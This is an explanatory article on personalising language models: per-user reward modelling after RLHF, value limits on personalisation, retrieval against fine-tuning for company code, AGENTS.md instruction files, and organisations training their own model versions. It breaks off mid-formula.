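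Each user in the benchmark also has only one activity, and Sui and colleagues trained a separate bank of factors for each task. They leave factors that work across tasks to future research. But the developer writes code, commit messages and emails, and her habits in one may carry over to another.

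## Learning what one person prefers

An adapter trained on the developer's writing can learn how she writes, but not which answers she likes to read. Her choices between answers are better evidence of that. If an application shows her two answers to her question about failed payments and she picks the shorter one, she reveals something about her taste without having to describe it. Companies already train language models on choices like this, but they usually pool everyone's choices, so the model suits the majority.

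### One reward for everybody

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same request, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer y to a request x a score r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry formula, from 1952, converts two scores into the probability that a person picks the first answer:

P(y₁ over y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

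When two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person chooses either one is 50%. A gap of 1 raises the chance for the higher-scoring response to 73%, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

Developers then train the language model to write answers that score well. The reward model only approximates people's judgement, so they also penalise the language model for moving far from its starting point. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, write the target as

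maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

E[r(x, y)] is the average reward, and π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to answers. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalised. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common shortcut, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model, because it uses β · log(π/π₀) as the reward.

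The best possible solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose 60% of users always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones. Short answers then win 60% of the pooled comparisons, so training sets the reward gap to ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the starting model writes short and long answers equally often and β is 0.1, the odds of a short answer become (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The trained model then gives short answers 98% of the time, even to the 40% of users who prefer long ones.

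A heavier penalty doesn't solve this. With β at 1, the model would give short answers 60% of the time regardless of who asked, so only 52% of answers would suit the person asking. The lopsided model does better, at nearly 60%. Satisfying both groups requires information about who is asking.

The pooled data would also look the same if everyone were undecided and picked the short answer three times in five. The Bradley-Terry formula allows for inconsistent choices, but the usual training assumes that everyone has the same tastes, as Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. They cite earlier work in which a weak majority preference led a reward model to ignore a minority that stood to lose a great deal.

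### Giving the reward model information about the user

Poddar and colleagues' method, variational preference learning (VPL), replaces r(x, y) with r(x, y, z), where z is a vector that represents the user. An encoder reads some of the user's past comparisons and estimates a probability distribution for z. Training maximises

E[log P(choice | z)] − KL(q(z | comparisons) ‖ p(z))

The first part rewards correct predictions of the user's other choices. The second keeps the encoder's distribution q close to a common starting distribution p, which discourages the encoder from memorising each user. The only extra information VPL needs is which comparisons came from the same person.

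Poddar and colleagues reported rewards 10% to 25% more accurate than those of existing methods. But Singh and colleagues object that the tests used only a few kinds of artificial user, such as one who valued helpfulness and one who valued honesty. The encoder can also give everyone nearly the same vector when each person supplies few comparisons. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a successor that gives the vector less influence when the user's preferences are uncertain. In personalised RLHF, a related approach, developers feed a user vector to the language model itself and train it with DPO.

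Singh and colleagues instead put the user's comparisons in the prompt as text. They train the model on many simulated users, so it learns to infer a new user's tastes from a few examples. N comparisons have 2ᴺ possible patterns of choices, so eight comparisons can separate at most 256 types of user. The model can also write a description of the user before it answers, and the user could read and correct this description.

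Text about a user doesn't always help a reward model. *Personalized RewardBench* found that simply adding the user's profile lowered accuracy, because the profile described past interactions and the model had to infer what they implied for a new question. One remedy it tested was to have another model first turn the history into a list of criteria for judging answers to the question.

### Mixing a few shared rewards

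Another approach, reward factorisation, assumes that people differ mainly in how much weight they put on the same few qualities. A user's reward is then a weighted sum:

rᵤ(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_Kφ_K(x, y)

Each φ is a reward that all users share, and each user has their own weights w. Suppose φ₁ measures brevity and φ₂ completeness, and that a short answer scores 1 for brevity and 0 for completeness, while a long one scores the reverse. If the developer's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, her total reward is 0.6 higher for the short answer, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 65% probability that she will choose it. For a colleague with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the probability is 40%.

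*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) learns the shared rewards and each user's weights together from many users' comparisons, so nobody has to define rewards such as brevity or completeness. For a new user, it keeps the shared rewards fixed and learns only a few weights. This took 9 comparisons per new user in a test with simulated people, 50 in one on summaries, and about 4 in one on conversations.

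*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduces PReF, a method that reduces the number of comparisons by choosing them carefully. PReF shows the user the pair of answers for which its uncertainty about the user's weights makes the choice hardest to predict. Once it is clear that the developer likes brevity, another choice between a long and a short answer would add little information, so the next pair tests something else, such as formality. PReF needs 10 to 20 comparisons from a new user. In a simulation, 15 well-chosen comparisons worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

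A fixed set of weights, like a standing instruction, can apply a preference where it doesn't belong. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* that most studies assume a user's preferences stay the same across contexts, because a system that lets them vary is complicated to build.

The weights may also be wrong when they are based on only three or four choices. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces VRF, a method that represents each user by a distribution instead of a point. The distribution is wide if the user has made few or inconsistent choices, and training then relies less on the estimated reward. VRF calculates a new user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for methods that have to run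 an optimisation. These figures exclude the time the language model takes to read the user's past comparisons.

### From a personal reward to a personal answer

A reward model only scores answers, so something else has to produce an answer that scores well. Training a language model for every user would bring back the costs of private adapters. Developers can instead train one model for each shared reward and average their weights in the user's proportions:

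θᵤ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + w_Kθ_K

Here θ₁ to θ_K are the weights of the trained models. A provider can mix these K models for any user without further training. Personalized Soups, a 2023 method, works this way, but somebody has to define the objectives in advance and each user has to state how much each one matters. Bose and colleagues propose learning each user's weighting of the objectives from comparisons instead. As with a merged adapter, each mixture serves only one user.

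Other methods leave every model's weights alone and steer the text as the model generates it. The simplest is best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers and the application picks the one with the highest personal reward. Reward-guided decoding raises or lowers the probabilities of individual tokens according to the reward they seem likely to lead to. Some methods mix the token predictions of several models, each trained for a different objective. Proxy-tuning needs only a small model trained on the desired behaviour and an untrained copy of it:

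new scores = large model's scores + (trained small model's scores − untrained small model's scores)

These scores are the numbers a model converts into token probabilities. If training raised the small model's scores for tokens that lead to shorter answers, the large model's scores for those tokens now rise too. According to Xie and colleagues, reward-guided methods have to evaluate rewards during generation, which takes a lot of computing power and makes them hard to use in services that must answer many requests quickly.

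A personal reward model may add little if the language model already has the user's profile in its context. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) generated every candidate answer with the profile in the prompt and used a small ranker to pick the one closest to what the user would have written. On three datasets, this method used no comparisons from the user and did as well as VPL, the best reward factorisation method tested.

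In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025), Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues describe a more direct method, UserAlign. It generates a pool of 20 answers to one question and asks the user to compare a few pairs. It assumes that she always chooses consistently, so each choice rules out every set of tastes that would have led to the other choice. It then gives her the answer from the pool that best fits the remaining tastes.

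### Do personal rewards predict people's choices?

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which 1,500 people from 75 countries judged answers from different models. They reported that LoRe correctly predicted 71.0% of choices, compared with 62.5% for a pooled reward model, even though there were only about four comparisons per person.

In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) traced the scores to a formatting mistake. The published code stored the preferred answer as ordinary text and the rejected one as a list, so brackets and quotation marks revealed which answer was preferred. In their replication, correcting this reduced accuracy from about 98% to 59%, no better than the general reward model that LoRe started from. Correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicated that the bug had also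 affected the published results.

A comparison by Lee and colleagues from the same year is more informative. The table gives the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly, averaged over users in the training data and new users. The users in PersonalLLM are simulated, while TL;DR contains real workers' choices between summaries of Reddit posts, here with 150 training comparisons per worker.

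| Method | PersonalLLM (simulated) | TL;DR (real) | PRISM (real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 90.4 | 60.9 | 60.1 |
| VPL | 86.6 | 57.7 | 59.2 |
| PAL | 89.0 | 61.2 | 60.8 |
| LoRe | 89.0 | 61.7 | 60.0 |
| VRF | 95.3 | 62.9 | 61.8 |

PAL represents each user by an ideal point and ranks answers higher the closer they are to it. VRF scored about five points higher than the pooled model with simulated users, but only about two points higher with real people. Most of the other personalised methods did little or no better than the pooled model.

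The simulated users also suit reward factorisation unusually well, because each one's taste is a weighted sum of ten existing reward models, and the method assumes people's preferences have this form. In the version in the table, the users are as different from each other as possible, and most follow just one of the ten models. Real people may disagree in less regular ways, and they can change their minds or choose carelessly.

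Even VRF's small gain on PRISM may not all come from knowing the user, since VRF also differs from the pooled model in how it is built and trained. Eldagla and colleagues isolated the personal part by splitting each user's weights in two:

wᵤ = w̄ + δᵤ

All users share the weights w̄, and δᵤ is each user's difference from them. Setting every δᵤ to zero gives a pooled model. The test covered 200 people from the Community Alignment dataset, who had made a median of 225 comparisons each. The shared weights predicted choices about three points better than the original reward model. Adding personal weights changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, and even people with more than 200 comparisons gained nothing. For new users, personal weights learned from five comparisons made predictions 1.2 points worse. Personal weights also brought no reliable gain on PRISM.

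The method can find individual tastes when they are strong and simple. With 60 simulated users who often wanted opposite things, personal weights predicted 91% of choices, while a single shared set predicted 52%. When Eldagla and colleagues planted an artificial disagreement in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. Their result on the unaltered datasets makes it doubtful that current methods can learn much about a person from them. People may still have individual preferences, because the method relies on one reward model's fixed representation of each answer and could have missed weaker or more complicated ones.

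*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) found a similar result on a smaller scale. It divided 21 workers into two groups and trained a reward model for each. The models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices correctly, compared with 52.1% for a single model trained on both groups. Guessing would give 50%. A bigger model doesn't necessarily help. In *P-GenRM* (2026), enlarging an ordinary reward model from 8 billion to 70 billion weights raised accuracy from 67.2% to 71.1% on choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models, but only from 63.3% to 63.4% on PRISM.

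### Do people like the personalised answers?

Results look much better in trials where people judged finished answers. Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers, learned each one's weights from 15 comparisons and then showed them 15 more pairs. Each pair contained an answer from GPT-4o and a version of it that PReF had adapted to the volunteer. The volunteers chose the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). FSPO, which Singh and colleagues trained on simulated users, won 70% of comparisons with an unpersonalised model in a study with real people and 87% with simulated users.

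These trials compare a personalised answer with a default one, not with one adapted to somebody else, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from tailoring answers to the individual. Many of the volunteers may have wanted the same change, such as less padding. Eldagla and colleagues' shared weights improved predictions without using any information about the individual, and a similar shared improvement could account for some of the 67%.

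Shenfeld and colleagues also compared PReF with instructions that PRISM participants had written for themselves. Answers that followed the instructions won 61.9% of comparisons with ordinary answers, while PReF's answers won 76.7% after five choices and 80.2% after ten. Language models, rather than the participants, supplied the preferences and judged the answers, so these results are not strong evidence for learning from choices.

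UserAlign, which has the largest trial with real people, shows that a few comparisons help the system find an answer that someone likes. Pădurean and colleagues recruited 960 participants and asked some of them to compare food suggestions according to their own tastes. These participants preferred UserAlign's choice to the default answer 79.2% of the time after five comparisons and 85.8% after ten. Choosing the pairs at random gave 73.3% and 76.7%, and a random answer from the pool beat the default only 43.8% of the time.

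But UserAlign treats each question separately, so if the developer compares ten pairs of dinner suggestions on Monday, she has to start again on Tuesday. That effort might be worthwhile for an image or an important letter, but hardly for a question about a failed payment. The trial is therefore better evidence for offering people a choice of answers than for learning a lasting model of their tastes.

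### Should values follow the individual too?

Few people would object to an assistant that learns to give the developer short answers. But it could use the same methods to learn which religious, political or moral views please her, because the formulas treat tastes and convictions the same way.

Guan and colleagues give an example that lies between the two. Several users ask what happens after death. One prefers an answer based on medical research about the end of brain activity, while another prefers one that draws on the Bible and presents life after death as a promise. Guan and colleagues regard both as legitimate personalisation, although the answers differ in what they claim as well as in tone.

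One argument for letting a model's values vary between users is that pooling their preferences can underrepresent minority views. If 60% of users held one moral view and 40% another, ordinary training could produce a model that gives the majority's view 98% of the time, which is a more serious problem than answers of an unwelcome length. Guan and colleagues add that preferences from different value systems may have no common scale, so it is unclear what their average would mean. A pooled model is also not neutral, because a single target risks imposing the developers' values on everyone. Ziems and colleagues explain that the people who compare answers bring their own outlook, while managers and clients with power over them often decide which values take priority.

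The main argument for limits on personalisation is that a model can harm people other than its user. A user may be satisfied with help deceiving a customer, even though it harms the customer. Ziems and colleagues give the example of patients whose doctor uses a language model to take notes. The model's mistakes affect the patients, but their preferences don't enter its training because they never use it. Another reason for limits is that users may choose flattering answers over true ones.

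In 2024, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that personalisation should have limits. Governments would set the outermost limits, organisations that provide models could add their own, and users would be free to adapt the model within those limits. Guan and colleagues similarly put helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness before personal preferences.

One objection to limits on personalisation is that people interpret the principles behind them differently. Ziems and colleagues observe that guidelines around the world mention privacy, safety and justice, but that people differ widely on how to put these into practice. Laws tend to express the dominant view and lag behind the technology. Critics can also object that a company's users never agreed to its limits. Defenders can reply that people can at least challenge a published rule, whereas a learned weight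 is hidden even from the user it describes. Disagreement is also a weaker objection to narrow limits, such as a ban on helping with fraud, than to a company's position on a disputed moral question.

The way a system combines the two kinds of value matters as well. If honesty is just one term in the weighted sum, a strong preference for agreeable answers can outweigh it. In models that allow negative weights, like the one Eldagla and colleagues tested, a user's weights could even reward dishonesty. A firm limit needs a separate condition:

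choose the y with the highest rᵤ(x, y) among answers where s(x, y) ≥ c

Here s measures how well an answer meets the common standard, and c is the lowest acceptable score. An answer that scores below c is unacceptable however well it matches the person's preferences, but someone still has to define s and choose c.

With such a condition, there is a good case for letting users choose the framework of an answer when the facts are unsettled and nobody else would be harmed. An assistant can explain what Christians believe about death to someone who wants a Christian answer, without presenting those beliefs as established fact. Inferring her religion from the answers she picked is much harder to justify, especially when current methods struggle to learn anything individual from such choices. She can instead ask for a Christian perspective in one sentence, and delete that sentence if she changes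 her mind.

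## Adapting a coding model to one company's code

Adapting a coding assistant to a company depends more on facts about the company's code than on matters of taste. A general model's training data doesn't cover internal functions such as `chargeAgain` or the company's own terms. It also doesn't include which command builds the software, or the fact that the full set of tests takes half an hour and nobody runs it for a small change.

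The reasons for past decisions are the hardest information to give the model. The code may show that no service writes to the payments database directly, but the accident that led to the rule may be recorded only in an old email, which a search of the code won't find.

Most of the evidence comes from completion tools, which suggest the next line or lines as a programmer types. *RAG or Fine-tuning?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that six open coding models exactly predicted the next line of internal code at the Chinese company Tencent in only 24.8% of cases on average.

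### Searching the codebase

An application can search a company's code much as it searches a user's history, but it has to split the text differently, because a piece that starts halfway through a function is hard to use. Wang and colleagues therefore split 120,000 files into whole functions and classes where they could, which gave 914,667 pieces.

The search can then look for definitions or for similar code. Suppose the developer is writing a function that refunds a customer. If she has already typed `chargeAgain`, a search for definitions returns that function's code. Even if she has never heard of it, a search for similar code might return a colleague's function for failed payouts, which calls `chargeAgain` and shows how to handle its errors.

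*A Deep Dive into Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Code Completion* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared these searches on the code of WeChat, Tencent's messaging service. The search covered 1,669 internal projects, and 26 open models had to complete 100 functions chosen by three senior developers. The scores below are for CodeBLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the model's code matches the original in wording, structure and data flow. CodeBERT and GTE-Qwen are embedding models, so they search by meaning.

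| What the model received | OpenCoder 1B | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | DeepSeek-V3 671B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the unfinished function | 23.3 | 38.1 | 35.2 |
| Definitions of functions it uses | 23.1 | 42.2 | 42.2 |
| Similar code, found by CodeBERT | 23.6 | 38.7 | 38.1 |
| Similar code, found by BM25 | 27.6 | 55.8 | 55.1 |
| Similar code, found by GTE-Qwen | 22.1 | 60.8 | 60.3 |
| Similar code, found by BM25 and GTE-Qwen | 18.5 | 63.7 | 63.6 |

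When the search was good, similar code helped the two larger models far more than definitions did. With the best search, the 32-billion-weight model did as well as one with 20 times as many weights. BM25 and GTE-Qwen returned entirely different code for 64 of the 100 functions, which probably explains why using both worked best. Small models often handled the extra text poorly. So did CodeLlama 70B, a large but older model, which scored lower with every kind of retrieval than with none.

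Keyword search did surprisingly well, even though it misses `chargeAgain` when a developer asks in plain English about retrying a payment. A completion tool searches with unfinished code instead, which already contains the company's own identifiers.

CodeBLEU measures how closely generated code resembles the reference code, without running it. Yang and colleagues therefore asked three other developers to rate completions of 52 functions by three models. Completions made using both searches were again rated highest, but about 52% of the errors the developers marked were missing or wrong logic, which better search may not fix.

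### Retrieval against fine-tuning at Tencent

Wang and colleagues used 120,000 C++ files, containing 25.5 million lines or 401 million tokens, both as a store to search and as training text. They tested four versions of Qwen2.5-Coder and two of DeepSeek-Coder, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights. For each of 50,000 test items, a model read 20 lines from a file outside the store and had to write the next line. With retrieval, the model also read five pieces of code from the store.

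An exact match requires the model's whole line to be identical to the real one. Edit similarity gives partial credit, which is higher when fewer changes would turn the model's line into the real one. The table gives averages for the six models.

| Method | Exact match (%) | Edit similarity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 24.8 | 60.5 |
| Random pieces of company code | 24.2 | 59.9 |
| Definitions of functions in the 20 lines | 27.0 | 62.0 |
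| Fine-tuning | 44.2 | 73.5 |
| Similar code, found by BM25 | 53.8 | 74.4 |
| Fine-tuning and BM25 | 57.4 | 76.9 |

Random company code did not help, so the gain from retrieval came from finding relevant code. Retrieval with BM25 or CoCoSoDa, an embedding model for code, did better than fine-tuning, while retrieval with three other embedding models did worse. With BM25, even the smallest model reached 52.5%, compared with 50.5% for the largest Qwen model after fine-tuning. Combining retrieval and fine-tuning gave the best results, though fine-tuning added only 3.7 points to the score with BM25 alone.

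Retrieval kept benefiting from more code after the gains from fine-tuning had become small. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with 30,000, 60,000, 90,000 and 120,000 files, using the three smallest Qwen models. Both methods gained most from the first 30,000 files. Going from 90,000 to 120,000 added 2.26 points to exact match with BM25 retrieval but only 0.35 with fine-tuning. Retrieval can still benefit from a new file if it contains the one relevant function, whereas a model trained on 90,000 files has probably already learned the company's common patterns.

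Fine-tuning also costs more than retrieval up front but less per request. It took between 3.5 and 41.4 hours on eight A100 GPUs, while indexing the code for BM25 retrieval took two minutes. Retrieval then lengthened the average request from 246 tokens to about 2,500, and the models' output fell from 4,031 tokens a second to 874. A fine-tuned model answers at its normal speed, but it needs more training to learn about code written after it was fine-tuned, and in these tests it also lost some general programming skill.

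The scores may overstate how much either method would help a programmer at work. The test files came from the same snapshot of the codebase as the other files, so the store could contain code written after the line the model had to predict, including later copies of that line. The models were also given only 20 lines of the current file, though a real tool could supply the whole file. This probably made the unadapted models look weaker than they are.

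### One organisation's code or one developer's

If a company does train a model, it could train one on everyone's code or a separate version for each developer. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2025), in *Why Personalizing Deep Learning-Based Code Completion Tools Matters*, compared these options using the work of 136 developers on Java projects at two open-source organisations, Apache and Spring. The models had to complete the end of code that a developer had added. The researchers tested them on each developer's 500 most recent examples and trained them only on older code, which avoids the problem with Tencent's snapshot.

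The table shows how often the model's code was identical to the developer's, averaged over the ten most active developers from each organisation. Giagnorio and colleagues trained T5, an older kind of language model, themselves, without any of the organisation's code. They adapted Code Llama with LoRA.

| Model | General version | Trained on the developer's code | Trained on the organisation's code |
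|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 60 million weights | 26.8% | 30.8% | 33.2% |
| T5, 750 million weights | 31.9% | 35.1% | 37.5% |
| Code Llama, 7 billion weights | 46.5% | 49.3% | 50.3% |

Adapting the model to the organisation's code helped more than adapting it to the developer's own code at every model size. Only the smallest model was tested on all 136 developers, and for that model the organisation's code worked better for 89% of Apache developers and 81% of Spring developers.

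Training on the organisation's code worked better than training on the developer's own code because there was more of it. Developers had between 1,000 and 46,600 training examples of their own, while the organisation's sets usually held hundreds of thousands. When Giagnorio and colleagues cut the organisation's set to the size of the developer's, the only clear differences, for five of 20 developers, favoured the developer's own code. So an example from the developer is more useful than one from a colleague, but one person doesn't write enough of them. The organisation's code also worked better than the same amount of unrelated public code, with clearly better results for 12 of the 20 developers and clearly worse results for none.

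Some of the gain came from local conventions that a general model cannot predict. In one Apache project, methods that fetch a value call a function named `readProperty`. The model trained on the developer's code predicted this call, while the general model suggested something else. A few developers who wrote a lot of such repetitive code had much larger gains than the rest. For one, exact matches rose from 28.8% to 70.0% with the model trained on the organisation's code. These cases raise the average. Among the Apache developers whom the organisation's model helped, the median gain was four percentage points.

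The smallest T5 model, once trained on the organisation's code, matched a general T5 model 12.5 times its size, so a company could save money by running the small one. However, the general Code Llama beat the customised 750-million-weight T5 by nine points. Code Llama had probably seen Apache and Spring code in its own training, so this isn't a fair test of a private codebase, but it suggests that a small customised model will not always match a better general one. Giagnorio and colleagues did not test retrieval, which could have supplied `readProperty` without any training.

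### Agents that read the repository

A coding agent works in the repository, the folder that holds a project's code, and uses programs to search, read, edit and test the code, so it doesn't depend on a single search. If asked to make the software retry failed payments, it might search for "retry", open a few files, notice a call to `chargeAgain` and look up its definition. It then edits the code, runs the tests and uses any error messages to correct its work. Because it reads the current files, nobody has to maintain an index or retrain the model when the code changes. But it may need dozens of steps, each of which takes time and costs money.

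Companies can shorten this exploration with an instruction file, which the agent receives at the start of every task. The file is usually called AGENTS.md, though Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md. It typically describes the layout of the repository, the commands for building and testing, and the team's conventions. More than 60,000 public repositories have one. Many agents can also write the file after looking through the code.

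In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help. They collected 138 tasks from 12 little-known Python repositories whose developers had written such a file. The developers' files averaged 641 words. Each agent tried each task with no file, with a file generated by a language model, and with the developers' file. An attempt counted as a success if the resulting code passed every test.

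| Agent and model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% ($1.15) | 65.2% ($1.33) | 70.3% ($1.30) |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% ($0.38) | 68.1% ($0.57) | 68.1% ($0.54) |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% ($0.18) | 50.7% ($0.20) | 55.8% ($0.19) |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3 30B | 45.7% ($0.13) | 47.1% ($0.15) | 53.6% ($0.15) |

The amounts in brackets are the average cost per task. Developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 points on average, which could easily be chance, and generated files lowered it by about two points. Both raised the cost by roughly a fifth. On 300 further tasks from popular repositories, generated files again made no real difference to the success rate and raised costs by 20%.

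The agents followed the files. When a file mentioned the package manager uv, they used it 1.6 times per task, and they almost never used it otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which accounts for much of the extra cost. Agents given a description of the repository's layout took about as many steps to reach a relevant file as agents without one. Much of the files' content probably repeated what the agents could read elsewhere, since generated files improved success by 2.7% on average when Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all other documentation. They recommend writing these files by hand and including only requirements that the README, a project's usual introduction, does not cover.

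Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reached a similar result with newer models. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 completed 53.3% of its attempts without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex with GPT-5.5 fell from 58.8% to 56.9%. The study used only 17 tasks, too few to rule out a useful effect. Khatri's analysis of the failures is more informative. In several near misses, the agent had the facts it needed but made an engineering mistake. In one, the agent had to renew a login token before the token expired, but it wrote code that retried after a request failed, a mistake that a description of the repository would not have prevented.

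A file can still save time. In one of Khatri's repositories, the file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the warning in its context, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and the average time fell from 45 minutes to 34. The result comes from only five tasks, but how long the tests take is the sort of local fact that has to be supplied to a general model.

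Both evaluations may underrate instruction files for a private company. The repositories were public, and in Gloaguen and colleagues' tests a language model had rewritten each task as a detailed specification, which left less for a file to add. A company also wants more than code that passes tests. An agent's code may pass every test and still break the rule the developer's team cares about most, such as by writing directly to the payments database. Checking for such violations would be a better test of whether the file is worth having.

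### The C3 AI case

Code written on the platform of C3 AI, an American software company, is unusually different from public code. Programmers there use the C3 AI Type System, a private language for describing data and business rules. *Why C3 AI Fine-Tunes Its Own Models* (Delgoshaie, Vaddi and colleagues, 2026) is the company's own account of three ways to help a model work with the language. The evaluation used 97 internal tasks, each an empty function with a description, and a model passed a task if its code passed the tests.

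| Method | Tasks passed | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| General models with one search of the documentation | 11% | 1–2 seconds |
| General models as agents with tools | 60–61% | About 2 minutes |
| Narwhal, C3 AI's fine-tuned model | 74% | Under 1 second |

The general models were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Narwhal has 27 billion weights and runs on a single GPU. To make it, C3 AI continued pre-training an open model on the company's code and then used reinforcement learning, in which another language model scored the answers against a list of criteria.

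A single search brought no measurable improvement. Delgoshaie and colleagues conclude that the models lacked the fluency to use what they had retrieved, but much of the trouble may have been that one search did not return enough. The same general models passed about 60% of the tasks when they worked as agents and could consult the platform's documentation and interfaces through tools. The single search also covered documentation, while the best results at Tencent came from retrieving similar code.

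The 74% should be read with some caution because C3 AI designed the test itself and sells software for building such systems. Delgoshaie and colleagues don't say whether they kept the test functions out of Narwhal's training code. The lead over the agents is only about 13 tasks, and both general models now have stronger successors. The difference in speed is harder to dispute, and two minutes is far too long for suggestions that appear as someone types. C3 AI has not replaced general models altogether. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Narwhal handles work specific to C3 AI, while the wider platform can run on any model.

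### From completion to agents

Of the 2025 findings on code completion, the one that probably applies best to the agents of late 2026 is that similar code from the same company helps. An agent that searches for a function's name is matching keywords, as BM25 does, and can then read how colleagues use the function. Combining keyword search with search by meaning should also help agents, at least in a large codebase where they don't yet know which name to look for.

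It is less clear that retrieval would still beat fine-tuning with agents. Wang and colleagues gave small models one search and asked for one line of code. An agent can search again when the first attempt fails, which favours retrieval, but a model that already knows the company's libraries might need far fewer steps. C3 AI compared its fine-tuned model, Narwhal, with general models that had tools, but did not report how Narwhal does with the same tools, so the comparison doesn't settle the question. The gains from the two methods partly added up at Tencent and may do so for agents, but none of these studies tested that.

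Giagnorio and colleagues' results are also untested for agents. The organisation's code gave better results than one developer's because one developer had written too little, and that shortage remains with agents. But their measure rewarded code identical to the developer's, whereas an agent's code can differ in every line and still be correct. A small customised model may also match a larger one at completing a line but not at planning a change across ten files. In that kind of work, Khatri found that near misses came from engineering mistakes rather than missing facts.

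A company could check whether training a model on its own code helps. It would take an open model, train a copy on the repository as it stood six months ago, and give the original and the copy the same tools and the same recent tasks. It would then run the tests on each change and have its programmers judge, without knowing which model wrote it, whether the change follows the company's rules.

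## Organisations that train their own version of a model

Companies have made several models, including C3 AI's Narwhal, by training an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on their own material. An earlier approach was to build a specialised model from scratch. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, which has 50 billion weights, using a collection of about 700 billion tokens, roughly half of it financial text. It beat open models of similar size on financial tasks. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues found that the general model GPT-4 was better than BloombergGPT at judging the sentiment of financial news and answering numerical questions about company reports, but not at picking out names. Companies now usually start from a strong general model and add to it.

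### The usual recipe

An organisation first chooses a base model by testing candidates on its own work. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, compared models partly by how well each predicted the code in the company's private codebase.

The second step is continued pre-training, in which the model again learns to predict the next token, using a mixture of company and general text. It picks up new facts and terms from the company's text, and the general text helps it keep what it already knew. For the developer's employer, the mixture might contain its code, design documents and accident reports alongside public code and ordinary prose. According to Lorica, Cisco trained a small Llama model on billions of tokens of cybersecurity text, and ByteDance added a phase of training on e-commerce data for its model Valley3.

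Continued pre-training can add to a model's knowledge but make it worse at following instructions. So in the third step, the company fine-tunes the model on examples from experts, who write good answers or choose the better of two.

The last step is reinforcement learning with the company's own tools. The model attempts a task, and a program or another model scores the attempt. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model for the payments team could search the repository, edit the code and run the tests. It would score well if the tests passed and the new code did not write directly to the payments database.

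### How Thomson Reuters built its model

Thomson Reuters mainly sells software for law, tax and compliance. News is less than a tenth of its business, as its chief technology officer, Joel Hron, says in The Data Exchange's *Why Build Your Own AI Model When Frontier Models Already Exist?* (2026). The company first tried simple LoRA fine-tuning, which improved the tasks it targeted but made the model worse at others.

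The Thomson model launched in August 2026. Chen, Parker and colleagues made it from Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model with 397 billion weights, and trained all its weights instead of adding an adapter (*Thomson*, technical report, 2026).

They began with a step that most companies leave out, changing how Qwen answers politically contested questions. They recorded the model's internal vectors for sensitive and neutral prompts, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction v. They then edited some of the weight matrices so that less of each matrix's output lay along v:

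vᵀW′ = (1 − λ)vᵀW

Here λ is the share removed. Many edits satisfy this equation, so Chen and colleagues chose one they expected to disturb the model's other predictions as little as possible. They then ran a short round of DPO on pairs of answers in which the better one fitted a public set of principles. They call the result Snowdon.

Continued pre-training used a mixture of 200 billion tokens, reduced from a collection of over 19 trillion. A third was company documents, a third was rewritten versions of such documents, and a third was general text. In one example, a court opinion about prisoners who objected to being transferred became a short lesson that set out the legal questions, analysed them and ended with questions and answers. Such rewritten text resembles the exchanges that a model sees in later training. LawNext, a legal technology site, reports that the company trained the model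 exclusively on its own content at this stage, but this omits the general text.

Continued pre-training damaged the model's general abilities. Using fewer tokens, a lower learning rate or LoRA reduced the damage, but the model also learned less about law. After the later training stages, none of these gentler versions was better than a model that had skipped continued pre-training altogether. Chen and colleagues had more success with merging, which averages the weights from before and after:

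θ = θ₀ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)

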